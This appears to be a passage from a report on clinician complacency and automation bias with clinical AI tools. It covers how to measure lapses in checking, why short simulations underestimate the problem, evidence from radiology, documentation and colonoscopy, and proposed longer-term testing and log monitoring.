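In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. In their account, complacency and automation bias overlap, and both depend on where people direct their attention. If they are right, a hospital can't assume that an experienced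 nurse or a second checker will solve the problem. Their conclusion about training is older than today's clinical AI, so manufacturers should test whether it holds for their own product.

### Whether checking less is a mistake

A busy clinician may have good reason to check a reliable system less often, although the word "complacency" makes this sound like a fault. Suppose the sepsis adviser recommends an unsafe dose in 1 case in 500, and a full check takes two minutes and finds 80% of these errors. Checking every case then takes about 21 hours of a doctor's time for each unsafe dose stopped. If the typical error is a little too much fluid, the doctor could probably do more good by spending that time on other patients. If one in three of the errors would kill the patient, checking prevents one death for about every 63 hours of work, which few people would consider a waste.

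In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 interview study on chest X-rays, some radiologists said that with use they learned where the AI often goes wrong. They rechecked those findings more carefully and moved faster where it performed reliably. This could catch more errors than checking everything equally but shallowly. However, it depends on the radiologists being right about where the AI fails, and they learn this mainly from the mistakes they notice.

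The 1993 experiments fit both views. Participants attended to the tasks that needed constant input, which is reasonable if the automation usually works, but they missed failures that people with nothing else to do caught easily. Calling this a fault requires a standard for how much checking the risk justifies. People who check less than that are complacent, even if they feel efficient.

A manufacturer can't use the efficiency argument to defend its safety case. If the use-related risk analysis relies on doctors checking every dose, and doctors sensibly check one in five, the control is missing for the other four. Whether doctors are using their time well matters more when choosing a remedy. If they are, reminding them to be careful makes little sense, but making the check quicker does. Comparing the recommended dose with the current blood pressure on one screen, at ten seconds per case, would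 take about 83 minutes for every 500 cases instead of almost 17 hours.

### Measuring complacency

A team can compare the number of checks a clinician makes with the number the situation requires. If specialists decide that a nurse should compare the cuff with the sensor every hour, a nurse who makes three comparisons in a 12-hour shift has made 25% of the required 12. The specialists should set this standard before the study, based on how quickly a faulty sensor could harm the patient. Without it, the team can report that checking fell but can't judge whether clinicians still check often enough.

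Software logs show which information a clinician opened, such as the fluid chart or the original scan. Logs are cheap and work in live use, but they can't show whether the clinician looked at something that is always on display, like a bedside monitor. Eye tracking can show that, but not whether the clinician understood what they saw, because a doctor's eyes can rest on a high blood pressure reading while she thinks about something else.

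Another measure is whether people detect the first failure after a long run of correct outputs. Wickens and colleagues designed their experiment around this first failure. Each participant can provide only one result, so the measure requires many participants.

Because a missed error doesn't prove complacency, the team has to combine the outcome with evidence about checking.

| | Clinician missed the error | Clinician caught the error |
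|---|---|---|
| Looked at the decisive information | Misread it, gave the AI more weight, or didn't know the right answer | Checking worked |
| Did not look at it | Consistent with complacency, but an emergency elsewhere could also explain it | Another clue or a colleague gave the error away |

Even when someone misses an error without checking for it, that alone is weak evidence of complacency. The evidence is stronger if the same person checked more at the start and less as the automation kept performing well, but tiredness could cause the same decline. AHRQ warns of a "vigilance decrement" when AI rarely errs, but people also lose concentration when they watch a monitor without any automation. The study therefore needs a comparison group that does the same work unaided for the same length of time.

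### Why an hour of simulation is a weak test

In Festor and colleagues' simulation, two of the six recommendations were unsafe. A clinician who handles 20 cases a day using software that is wrong in 1 case in 500 would see an error once every 25 working days on average.

| | Six-case test | Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that are wrong | 2 in 6 | 1 in 500 |
| Average time between errors | About 20 minutes, at seven minutes a case | 25 working days |
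| Chance that six cases include an error | 100% | About 1.2% |

The test participant sees as many errors in under an hour as the clinician sees in ten working weeks. Errors at work are also irregular. If they occur at random, about one gap in seven between them will last longer than 50 working days. By the end of such a gap, the clinician has accepted more than 1,000 correct outputs in a row, compared with a handful for the test participant.

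The team can't fix this by using the real error rate in a normal session, because if 15 doctors each saw six cases, the whole test would have about a 16% chance of including even one error. Any affordable test has to make errors more common than they are in practice.

Participants also know that researchers are watching them use a new product, and many will guess that the test includes a deliberate error. They have no other patients to worry about, unless the team adds some to the scenario. Most have used the product only in training, so they haven't had time to develop the trust that comes from months of good results.

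Session length may matter less than it seems. Parasuraman and colleagues saw the difference in detection appear after about 20 minutes, when participants had other tasks to do. Treating patients differs from flying a simulator, so the timing may not be the same on a ward, but the result suggests that a team can make even a two-hour session more revealing by adding competing work and holding back the first error until the second hour. In the worked protocol for the sepsis adviser, the first planted error can come with the third patient, about 15 minutes in, which is probably too early.

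A short test can also understate how well clinicians will do, because they haven't yet learned the product's typical mistakes. If learning matters more than complacency, performance will improve after release. But if complacency matters more, clinicians could miss many more errors. A clinician who sees 20 cases a day for 220 days a year will meet about nine errors. If clinicians stopped 83% of errors, as in the intensive care simulation, 30 of them would miss a total of about 45 a year. If the rate fell to 50% after months of use, they would miss about 130.

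### Evidence from longer clinical use

Trust seems to grow with use in some hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* reports two surveys of a radiology department, six months apart, about software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The share of respondents who said the software made them feel more secure in their reporting rose from 46% to 78%. These percentages could come from as few as 24 answers in the first survey and nine in the second, so the rise is uncertain. Feeling more secure also doesn't necessarily mean checking less.

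In other settings, confidence fell. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a 2026 evaluation of chest X-ray prioritisation in Britain's National Health Service, found that concerns about the software's sensitivity and the accuracy of its interpretations were a bigger problem than staff had expected, although early worries about liability and workflow largely faded.

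False alarms can make radiologists sceptical. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely and routinely used software that flags bleeding inside the skull. Only 18.5% agreed that false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable, and 34% said the time spent on them outweighed the benefits. Two of the 65 said they trusted the software when it conflicted with their first impression. This looks like strong resistance to bad advice compared with the mammography experiments, in which radiologists often followed wrong suggestions.

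The same software can make clinicians distrust its alarms and become complacent when it raises none. Suppose 20 of 1,000 head scans show bleeding, and the software flags 19 of them along with 49 healthy scans. Almost three-quarters of its alarms are false, so radiologists learn to doubt them. Of the 932 scans it doesn't flag, only one contains a bleed. A radiologist who checks every unflagged scan thoroughly will find that the software was right hundreds of times in a row, and this experience leads to complacency.

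When Del Gaizo and colleagues asked about this directly, four radiologists (6%) agreed that they scrutinised a scan less thoroughly if the AI had labelled it negative. The true share could be higher, because people often don't notice themselves becoming less careful, and the 6% leaves out anyone who answered "neutral". Almost a third also said they felt legally vulnerable when overriding the software, so radiologists who say they distrust its conflicting advice may still sometimes follow it.

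Staff who use AI to draft documents admit more openly to skipping checks. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital. Of these, 56 used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT at least weekly for clinical documents. These regular users said they checked 70% of the drafts line by line on average, although 64% of them had come across an error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted the tools more tended to check less (a correlation of −0.31). The regular users may have skipped checks only on simple letters, which would be sensible. A single survey also can't show whether they used to check more, or whether trust caused some of them to check less.

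Records of what clinicians changed avoid the weaknesses of self-report, but they are hard to interpret. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* had editing data for 960 notes that AI drafted from recorded consultations. Physicians left 15% of them unedited and changed a median of 9% of the words. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 2% to 69%. Specialty explains some of this, since ear, nose and throat doctors changed far more than family doctors. An unedited note may have been perfect, or the physician may not have read it.

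*Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* (2026) reports that revisions per note fell from 1.36 to 1.26 after doctors started using AI, and presents this as a sign that the AI did not increase the burden of review. The comparison with the control group was inconclusive, so there may have been no real change. If there was one, either better drafts or careless reading could explain it. Distinguishing between them requires counting the errors that remain in the finished notes.

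*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* compared editing times in emergency departments. Among 164 clinicians who wrote notes both with and without AI, the median time spent actively editing was about 19 minutes with AI and 18 without. The similar times don't suggest hurried review, which is mildly reassuring. But they don't show how carefully clinicians checked the AI's text, because without AI, clinicians spend most of that time composing the note.

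### Loss of skill is a different problem

A complacent endoscopist and one who has lost skill would both miss a polyp that the AI failed to mark. The complacent one could find it but searches less because she relies on the AI, whereas the other searches and still doesn't find it. Once an endoscopist knows the AI is off, her detection should recover at once if she was complacent, but not if she has lost skill.

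*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined performance with the AI off. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks polyps, then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

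In examinations without AI, the share in which the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Since the endoscopists had no automation to monitor in these examinations, the fall is evidence about skill or habit, not complacency. A loss of perceptual skill within three months would be surprising in doctors with such long experience. They may instead have carried over a less thorough way of searching from the days when the AI was on.

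The fall may also have had a cause other than the AI. Patients in the later period were slightly younger and more often male. The fall persisted after statistical adjustment, but the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers didn't record. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation and trends over time as possible explanations. It found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to medical AI. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

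AI could also teach endoscopists to spot more polyps, for instance by repeatedly marking flat ones that they tend to overlook. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial, was designed to look for both gains and losses in skill, measured by the share of colonoscopies that detect a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

Loss of skill still matters for overrides, because a clinician who can no longer read a scan well alone can't recognise the AI's mistakes, however carefully she checks. Complacency needs a different remedy, because regular practice without the AI might preserve skill but wouldn't make anyone check more closely when the AI is on.

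### Tests that could come closer to ordinary use

The most direct improvement is a longer simulation. In a four-hour session at seven minutes a case, a doctor can see about 34 patients. The team could plant a single error in the last hour, give the doctor phone calls and other patients to deal with, and record throughout which information she checks. One error in 34 cases is still far more frequent than 1 in 500, but testing at 1 in 500 would take about 58 hours of cases per error. Even with the four-hour session, 59 doctors would spend 236 hours to produce only 59 responses to an error. The ethical problems are small, as long as hospitals can spare the staff and nobody goes straight from the simulation to a night shift. Participants would still know they were in a study, but they might think about it less after three hours of routine work.

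A hospital could also plant test cases in live work. For example, a radiology department could add an old, anonymised scan to the day's list under a fictitious name, with the AI's correct flag removed. Once the radiologist signs the report, the software would reveal the test before the report reaches anyone. This measures how well clinicians check the AI's output when they aren't expecting a test, have their usual workload and have already come to trust the system.

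An ethics committee should approve the scheme, and radiologists should agree in advance that test cases may appear, without knowing when. The software should pause the scheme on busy nights, because each fictitious scan takes time away from real patients. Managers should not see individual results, or staff will treat the scheme as a trap. The frequency of planted errors also matters, because one in every 500 cases would double the number of errors radiologists meet, which might itself make them more careful. The method suits scans, heart tracings and prescriptions, but not bedside pumps, because a fictitious patient can't be placed in an intensive care bed.

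Repeat testing is easier to arrange. A manufacturer could test the same clinicians before they start using the product, and again after three and twelve months, with new errors of similar difficulty. The AI should be switched off for some cases, to show whether skill has changed. If hospitals adopt the product at different times, clinicians at hospitals still waiting for it can serve as the comparison group that Budzyń and colleagues lacked. The main drawbacks are delay and dropouts, and clinicians who leave or stop using the product may be the ones who trusted it least. Each session is still short and observed, so repeat tests will detect growing trust or fading skill better than they detect lapses in everyday checking.

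Repeat testing also raises an ethical problem, because the manufacturer needs months of real use to get a result, and patients bear the risk in the meantime. Limiting the release to a few hospitals and automatically blocking the most dangerous outputs would reduce that risk.

After release, the manufacturer can monitor overrides through the product's log. A falling override rate alone doesn't show that clinicians are checking less, but other log entries help to interpret it. If doctors used to open the fluid chart before accepting 60% of recommendations and now do so for 15%, or if they accept most doses within three seconds of seeing them, they are probably checking less. But experienced users also work faster, so the manufacturer needs to know how many wrong outputs clinicians accept as well.

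Finding the wrong recommendations that doctors accepted takes a lot of work. If 1 recommendation in 500 is wrong and doctors miss 17% of the errors, only about 1 recommendation in 2,900 is both wrong and accepted. At five minutes per case, reviewers would need around 245 hours to find one by random sampling. They could find errors faster by concentrating on unusually large dose changes and on patients who deteriorated soon afterwards, but they would miss subtle errors, so they would still need a small random sample.

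Logs also put clinicians under surveillance. If a hospital uses them to discipline doctors, doctors will learn to open the fluid chart and close it without reading it, and the measure will become useless. The hospital should therefore separate this monitoring from individual appraisal, restrict access to patients' records and tell staff what it collects. The manufacturer should decide before release how large a drop in checking would lead it to repeat the override test or change the design. Otherwise it can easily dismiss each month's decline as growing expertise.
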